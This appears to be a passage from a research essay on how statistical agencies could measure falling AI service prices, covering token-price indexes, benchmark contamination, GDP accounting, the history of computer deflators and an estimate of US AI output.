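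The minimum price also tends to fall as the number of models grows. In Zhu's data, the number of models above the January 2025 median capability rose from 14 to 268 in 18 months. If prices had been spread evenly on a log scale between $0.10 and $10 at both the start and end of that period, that growth alone would have lowered the typical minimum by about 25%.

The choice of performance thresholds also affects the measured rate of price decline. Researchers often start tracking a performance level when a leading model first reaches it, which is when it is most expensive. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a given level falls by a factor of 75 per year at first, but by a factor of only 4.7 per year two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

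Contamination is a greater risk for a minimum price than for an average, because a single cheap model trained on the test questions can reach the threshold and set the price without being good enough for real work. All three fixed-score studies in the table that name their benchmarks use GPQA Diamond, one of the benchmarks that Zhu flagged for possible contamination.

These reasons don't fully account for the gap between the estimates. Zhu found that the price of the cheapest model above the January 2025 median capability fell by 0.46 a year in logs, slightly less than the main hedonic index did. Above the 75th percentile it fell by 0.84, but that figure ranged from 0.22 to 1.45 depending on the capability estimates. Following the cheapest model therefore doesn't necessarily produce a fall of 2 or more a year.

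Price data do not explain the gap between the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues and those of Zhu, because both took their prices from archived Artificial Analysis pages and their scores from Epoch AI. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models instead of only the most cost-effective ones, their estimated declines shrank by almost a factor of two. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from 2024, when prices were falling quickly, and part from counting tokens differently. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same models, months and tasks.

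Until someone does, the fixed-score estimates are most useful to a company that wants to know when it will be able to afford a particular use of AI. They are of little use for predicting its next bill if it always buys the newest model. A statistical agency has to describe what buyers as a group paid, which requires an average weighted by spending. Neither the 13-fold annual fall nor the matched-model fall of 7% would be a good choice for that purpose.

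### What an agency would still have to settle

Most individuals pay for AI through flat subscriptions, often with limits on use that sellers can change without changing the advertised price. Suppose a seller reduces the limit on a $20 monthly plan from 400 requests to 300. The price per request rises 33%, from 5 cents to 6.7 cents, for someone who always uses the full allowance. Someone who makes 100 requests a month loses nothing. A statistical agency could measure the effect only if it knew how many subscribers reach the limit.

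An AI service that used to be free has no price relative, because its old price was zero. If a seller ends a free service and its users start paying $10 a month, a matched-model index treats the paid plan as a new item and shows no increase. The CPI covers household spending, so leaving out free services is defensible, but it should account for the change when a free service starts to charge.

The agency has to decide whether a discounted price is for the same product. Suppose a seller charges 90% less for text its model has recently processed, and a customer reorganises its work so that 80% of its input qualifies. The customer's average input price falls by 72%, although the seller has not cut any price. An index that tracks the two kinds of token separately shows no change, while a per-task index shows the saving. The PPI has an advantage over public data because firms already report confidential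 transaction prices to BLS. BLS could ask AI companies for the average price that a fixed group of customers paid.

Developers also change models without changing their names. In Cottier and colleagues' price list, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o costs $7.50 per million tokens and the August 2024 version costs $4.38. People who compare chatbots also rate the newer version higher, at 1,337 compared with 1,285. A price collector who matches models by the name "GPT-4o" records a 42% fall in price, while one who matches by version records no change. Matching by name gives the more sensible answer here, but it would give the wrong one if a developer quietly replaced a model with a cheaper, worse version.

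An agency could detect such changes by running the same tasks every month. That would be expensive, and each task would need more than one run. Zou found that the number of reasoning tokens could differ by a factor of 9.7 between runs of the same query by the same model. The agency would also have to choose tasks that resemble what customers do, and update them as customers find new uses.

### Benchmark scores in official price indexes

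Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson suggest in *Counting AI* (2026), a Brookings Institution article, that experimental versions of the software price indexes could adjust for quality using AI benchmark scores or reliability measures. They also mention user satisfaction ratings and usage data from AI services. They worry that official figures miss the gain when a model becomes much more useful but its recorded cost stays the same.

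The aim is sound, but they give no formula for the hard part, which is converting a higher score into a dollar value. In the existing token indexes, the choice of benchmark scale alone can greatly change the result. For AI services sold by the token, at least hundreds of models have both prices and scores, which can be used to estimate what buyers pay for capability. No such market exists for a word processor with an added AI assistant, so the adjustment would be based on a guess, like the 25% pass-through that Barbarino and colleagues assumed.

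The proposal is therefore most promising as an experimental index for API services, published separately from the CPI. Customers who have to check every answer may find measures of reliability more useful than average scores. An agency could also reduce contamination by writing its own test questions and keeping them secret, but it would have to stop developers from storing the questions when it runs the tests.

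Makridis and Brynjolfsson separately propose an index of AI use based on the number of tokens that providers process, converted to a common unit. The index would be available quickly and would show which industries and regions use AI most. It would not measure output reliably, because the law firm's token count would triple if it switched from A to B, even if it produced the same number of summaries.

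No statistical agency appears to have announced plans for a price index of AI services in 2026. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review of US statistics from that year, describes federal surveys that ask firms whether and how they use AI, and others that researchers use to study its effects on jobs. Even basic figures on AI use depend on how the question is worded. When the Census Bureau began asking in November 2025 about AI use in any business function, instead of only in producing goods and services, the share of firms reporting use rose from 10% to 17%.

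The most relevant change for price measurement is that the 2025 round of the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, another survey of businesses, includes a new question about spending on AI. The answers could show how much weight AI services should have in a wider index, but not how to divide that weight among models. The results will take time to appear, since the latest available in mid-2026 were for 2023.

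An agency that may want a per-task index later would need to start recording token counts now, because nobody can measure how many tokens a proprietary model uses per task after it is withdrawn. Past prices are easier to recover, since the Internet Archive preserved enough web pages to reconstruct them. Zhu recommends measuring token counts every month.

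## Carrying the price index into real output

Suppose companies spend 20% more on AI services than they did a year earlier. If prices fell 7%, as in the matched-model index of token prices, real purchases grew 29% (1.20 ÷ 0.93 − 1). If prices fell 40%, as in Zhu's hedonic index, real purchases grew 100% (1.20 ÷ 0.60 − 1).

The two token indexes differ by 0.44 a year in logs, and so do the two measures of real growth. How much of that difference reaches GDP depends on who makes the product and who buys it.

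### From the product to GDP

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. If a domestic producer sells a product to households, foreign customers or firms that count the purchase as investment, an error in the product's measured price change affects real GDP growth in proportion to the product's share of GDP. For a product that makes up 1% of GDP, an error of 10 percentage points a year changes measured growth by about 0.1 percentage points.

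Correcting the price index for an imported product has almost no effect on real GDP. If all computers are imported, a steeper measured price decline raises real investment and real imports by the same amount, and GDP subtracts imports. National accountants have to correct both deflators, because correcting only the investment deflator would overstate real GDP growth.

Errors also cancel for inputs that other firms use up. Suppose that in year 1 an AI company with no purchased inputs sells $100 of services to a law firm, which sells $500 of legal services to households. In year 2 both amounts are unchanged, but the price of AI services has halved. The table shows year 2 values in year 1 prices. Value added is a firm's output minus the inputs it buys.

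| | Deflator misses the price fall | Deflator records it |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's value added | $100 | $200 |
| Law firm's output | $500 | $500 |
| Law firm's AI input | $100 | $200 |
| Law firm's value added | $400 | $300 |
| Total value added | **$500** | **$500** |

The better deflator makes the AI company look twice as productive and the law firm less productive, because the law firm used twice as much AI to provide the same services. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) sets out BEA's accounting for this. The growth of an industry's output price equals the growth of its input prices, weighted by their cost shares, minus its productivity growth. If AI makes up 2% of an industry's costs, revising the annual fall in AI prices from 0.07 to 0.51 in logs lowers the industry's measured productivity growth by 0.02 × 0.44, or about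 0.9 percentage points a year.

The error can still reach GDP if an agency deflates the buyer's own output with an index of input costs, as BEA does for software that firms write for themselves. If the programmers use AI tools and the index doesn't capture a fall in the tools' price, measured growth in real software investment is too low.

When a company rents servers from a cloud provider instead of buying them, its spending counts as the purchase of an input rather than as investment. The provider's servers still count as investment, but the provider's industry is also credited with income that, as Bontadini and colleagues point out, comes partly from capital its customers are using.

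### Computers and the productivity slowdown

Output per hour in American business grew by 3.26% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.44% a year from 2004 to 2014. If the faster pace had continued, business output in 2015 would have been $3 trillion, or 24%, higher. Some economists suspected that this extra growth had occurred but was missing from the statistics because they did not capture improvements in technology.

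Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, recalculated productivity with deflators based on outside research. For computers and related equipment, the official index fell 19.3% a year in the earlier period, while their alternative fell 27.3%. In the later period, the official index fell 6.6% a year and the alternative 18.6%, so the implied error grew from 8 to 12 percentage points.

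US production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business value added in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. As a rough guide, a price-index error of 8 points on 2.9% of output takes 0.23 points off growth, while an error of 12 points on 0.5% takes off 0.06.

| Annual growth in output per hour | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3.26% | 1.44% | 1.82 points |
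| New deflators for computers and communications equipment | 3.53% | 1.57% | 1.96 points |
| Also for software and specialised equipment | 3.64% | 1.63% | 2.01 points |
| Also counting more intangible investment, such as training | 3.75% | 1.62% | **2.13 points** |

Better measurement therefore raises growth in both periods and makes the slowdown larger. It has less effect on total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour does not explain. If measured investment growth is q points too low, measured output growth is too low by q times investment's share of output. In the long run, measured growth of the capital stock is also q points too low, which understates capital's contribution to output growth by q times capital's share of income. Because capital's share of income is larger than investment's share of output, true total factor productivity then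 grows slightly more slowly than published. With the first set of new deflators, the slowdown in total factor productivity growth rises from 1.33 to 1.46 points.

The large errors in the producer price index for microprocessors had little effect on GDP. Processors are inputs to computers, so errors in their prices affect GDP only through exports and imports, which were roughly equal for semiconductors.

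The evidence is weaker for software and specialised equipment, which had grown to 68% of information technology investment, and Byrne and colleagues adjusted those prices largely by judgement. They also tested the effect of software prices falling an extra 5% a year, but only after 2004. This added 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth, a small part of the gap. The slowdown was also marked in retailing and manufacturing, where measurement is relatively good. *Is the US Productivity Slowdown a Mirage?* (2016), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that a separate study reached the same conclusion about digital goods and services.

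### Denison's objection

Edward Denison, a former BEA official who studied the sources of economic growth, thought BEA should never have adopted the computer index from the IBM study. Denison, Hulten and colleagues debated the question in *Panel Discussion*. Between 1973 and 1988, BEA's deflator for computers fell 91%, while prices for business output as a whole rose 138%.

Denison wanted to separate growth due to saving from growth due to better knowledge. Since investing means giving up consumption, he would have measured investment by the consumption forgone, which in practice means deflating it with consumer prices. BEA's index counts a better computer as more capital, so growth due to better knowledge looks like growth due to saving.

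He also argued that the index measured neither what computers cost to make nor what they contributed. Suppose two new computers each do twice the work of an old one, but one needs half as much labour to run and the other twice as much. The index counts each as two old computers, although output per worker is four times as high with the first as with the second. This is a fair criticism of the characteristics in the index, but a regression that included running costs could in principle distinguish the two machines.

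Zvi Griliches replied that using consumer prices would not avoid the problem, because consumers also buy computers, cars and video recorders that keep improving, and would not show which industry's productivity had risen. Edwin Dean of the BLS added that firms choose between labour and equipment according to the prices they face, so a study of those choices needs equipment prices. Charles Hulten thought both sides were right about different questions. The usual method measures how much more a given amount of capital and labour can produce. Denison's approach measures how much lower growth would be without new technology, including the growth from extra capital that the technology makes affordable.

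Denison and Griliches agreed that BEA, which then calculated real output at fixed 1982 prices, was giving computers the wrong weight in every other year. By 1988, computers' weight in real output was three and a third times their share of actual spending. Denison pointed out that as computers get cheaper, additional ones go to less valuable uses, but BEA counted each at its full 1982 value.

The choice of prices used to measure real output can greatly change its growth rate. Suppose computers start at 1% of spending. Each year their price falls 20% and purchases rise 40%, while everything else keeps its price and grows 2%. After ten years, computers make up 2.5% of actual spending but 19% of output at the original prices. Real output growth in the following year is 9.3% at the original prices, but 2.9% with a Fisher index that uses data from only the latest two years.

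BEA made a chained Fisher index its main measure of real GDP in the mid-1990s. The change also addresses much of Denison's point about less valuable uses, because each additional computer now counts at roughly what buyers paid for it at the time. However, chained components no longer add up to the total, and the discrepancy is largest for products whose relative prices change fastest.

### Different deflators in different countries

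Statistical agencies have long disagreed about computer prices. In several countries, replacing the national price index for office and computing machinery with the American one changed the industry's measured labour productivity growth for the 1980s by more than a factor of ten.

The OECD still finds that agencies use "(sometimes very) different price indices" for information technology investment. It reasons that the prices of internationally traded products should change at similar rates everywhere, so most of the difference between the indices would come from how agencies calculate them. It therefore applies a harmonised set of deflators to all countries in its own productivity estimates. The reasoning is more convincing for laptops than for custom software, which local programmers write at local wages. Even for laptops, exchange rates and competition between shops can make price changes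 differ between countries.

A large gap between deflators can produce a much smaller gap in GDP growth. Schreyer (2002), in *Computer Price Indices and International Growth and Productivity Comparisons*, argues that the effect of switching deflators depends on whether the products are imported and whether they are final products or inputs. A country that imports all its computers could adopt the American index and see investment grow much faster with little change in GDP.

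The European Union's *Handbook on prices and volume measures in national accounts* (2016), the work of its statistical office, Eurostat, grades the available methods.

| Grade | Deflators for computers |
|---|---|
| A, most appropriate | A producer price index with hedonic adjustment, option prices or a regularly renewed sample |
| B, acceptable | Adjustment by judgement or production cost, or an American index if it represents domestic prices |
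| C, unacceptable | No quality adjustment, automatic linking, or an index for other electronic products |

The American CPI, which values computers by the cost of their components, would probably get a B grade. The handbook prefers using hedonic functions to adjust individual prices rather than to produce an index directly, but BLS later chose a direct time-dummy index for microprocessors.

A country that borrows the American index must decide how to allow for inflation and exchange rates. Suppose computer prices fall 20% in the United States, and general inflation is 3% there and 8% in the borrowing country. Using the index directly gives a 20% fall. Keeping the same fall relative to general prices gives 0.80 ÷ 1.03 × 1.08, or a 16% fall. If the dollar has risen 11% against the country's currency, adjusting for the exchange rate instead gives an 11% fall. For large equipment such as ships,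 the handbook recommends the inflation adjustment unless contracts are in a major currency.

Eurostat rejects using a hardware price index for software because hardware and software improve at different speeds. A task team sent a draft guidance note to the Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts in October 2020. The note suggests using quality-adjusted producer prices for packaged software and, in most cases, production costs for software that firms write for themselves. The international standard for national accounts agreed in 2025 lists AI systems as a type of software, but comparable data for enough countries are unlikely before about 2030, according to the OECD's *Investment*.

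### An estimate of American AI output

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by 145% in 2024 and by 142% in 2025, to $219 billion. It estimates that quality-adjusted AI output grew by 2,290% and 2,271% in the same two years.

One estimate of spending on AI computing starts with projections of data centres' electricity use. It converts the electricity into hours of chip use, based on the mix of AI chips and the power each type draws, then multiplies those hours by rental prices. Computing capacity grew by 214% in 2025, faster than spending, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

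There is very little data on how companies divide this computing between running models for users and developing new ones, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed an even split. For running models, they divided spending by a price index that tracks the cheapest model in each capability tier on OpenRouter. The price per token falls about 97% a year, but answers get 2.2 times longer, so they used a fall of 94%, or about 16-fold. For development, they multiplied the growth in computing capacity by nearly 3 to allow for better training methods.

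Estimated growth in 2025 was 3,754% for running models and 788% for development. The headline 2,271% is the arithmetic mean of these two rates. A Fisher index, which Korinek and McKelvey use elsewhere in the paper, would give about 1,750%. The choice of price index matters much more than how the two rates are averaged, as the table shows for 2025.

| Annual price fall for running models | Growth in output from running models | Total, arithmetic mean | Total, Fisher |
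|---|---|---|---|
| 94%, Korinek and McKelvey | 3,754% | 2,271% | 1,750% |
| 40%, Zhu's hedonic index | 304% | 546% | 500% |
| 7%, matched-model index | 161% | 474% | 380% |

The last two rows use token prices that are not adjusted for longer answers, so the comparison is rough. Most of the growth in those rows comes from development, which has its own large quality adjustment.

The 94% price decline is probably too steep for the whole market. It comes from the cheapest models, but Korinek and McKelvey apply it to all the computing that runs models. The figure implies that a unit of computing produced about 12 times as much quality-adjusted output in 2025 as in 2024. A small new model may achieve that on a fixed task, but a customer who always uses the largest models would see much less improvement.

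Even a correct figure could not simply be added to GDP growth. Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", which treats the AI sector as a separate economy that trades with the human one. In 2025 it was $251 billion at that year's prices but $31.2 trillion at 2023 prices, about as much as the whole American economy produced. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. Fixed 1982 prices caused the same problem, but in a far less extreme form.

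In the national accounts, AI services that other firms use as inputs cancel out of GDP, as in the law firm example. Model development can count as investment, so its deflator affects GDP more directly. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the measured quality gains had passed straight into final output. They call this an upper bound, and it is sensitive to the index formula. A Törnqvist index would give only about 1.6 points for 2025, because AI computing averaged about 0.5% of GDP over 2024 and 2025 and the natural log of a 23.7-fold increase is 3.17.

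The gains are unlikely to pass through in full. The economics blog Conversable Economist suggests that beyond some point extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users, much as Denison said of computers. Korinek and McKelvey think mismeasured AI could eventually have a material effect on headline GDP, though they do not claim it does today. They reason that AI may replace people, whereas earlier technologies needed people to work alongside them. Highfill and Samuels of BEA consider it crucial to measure each industry's spending on AI and to build constant-quality deflators for it.
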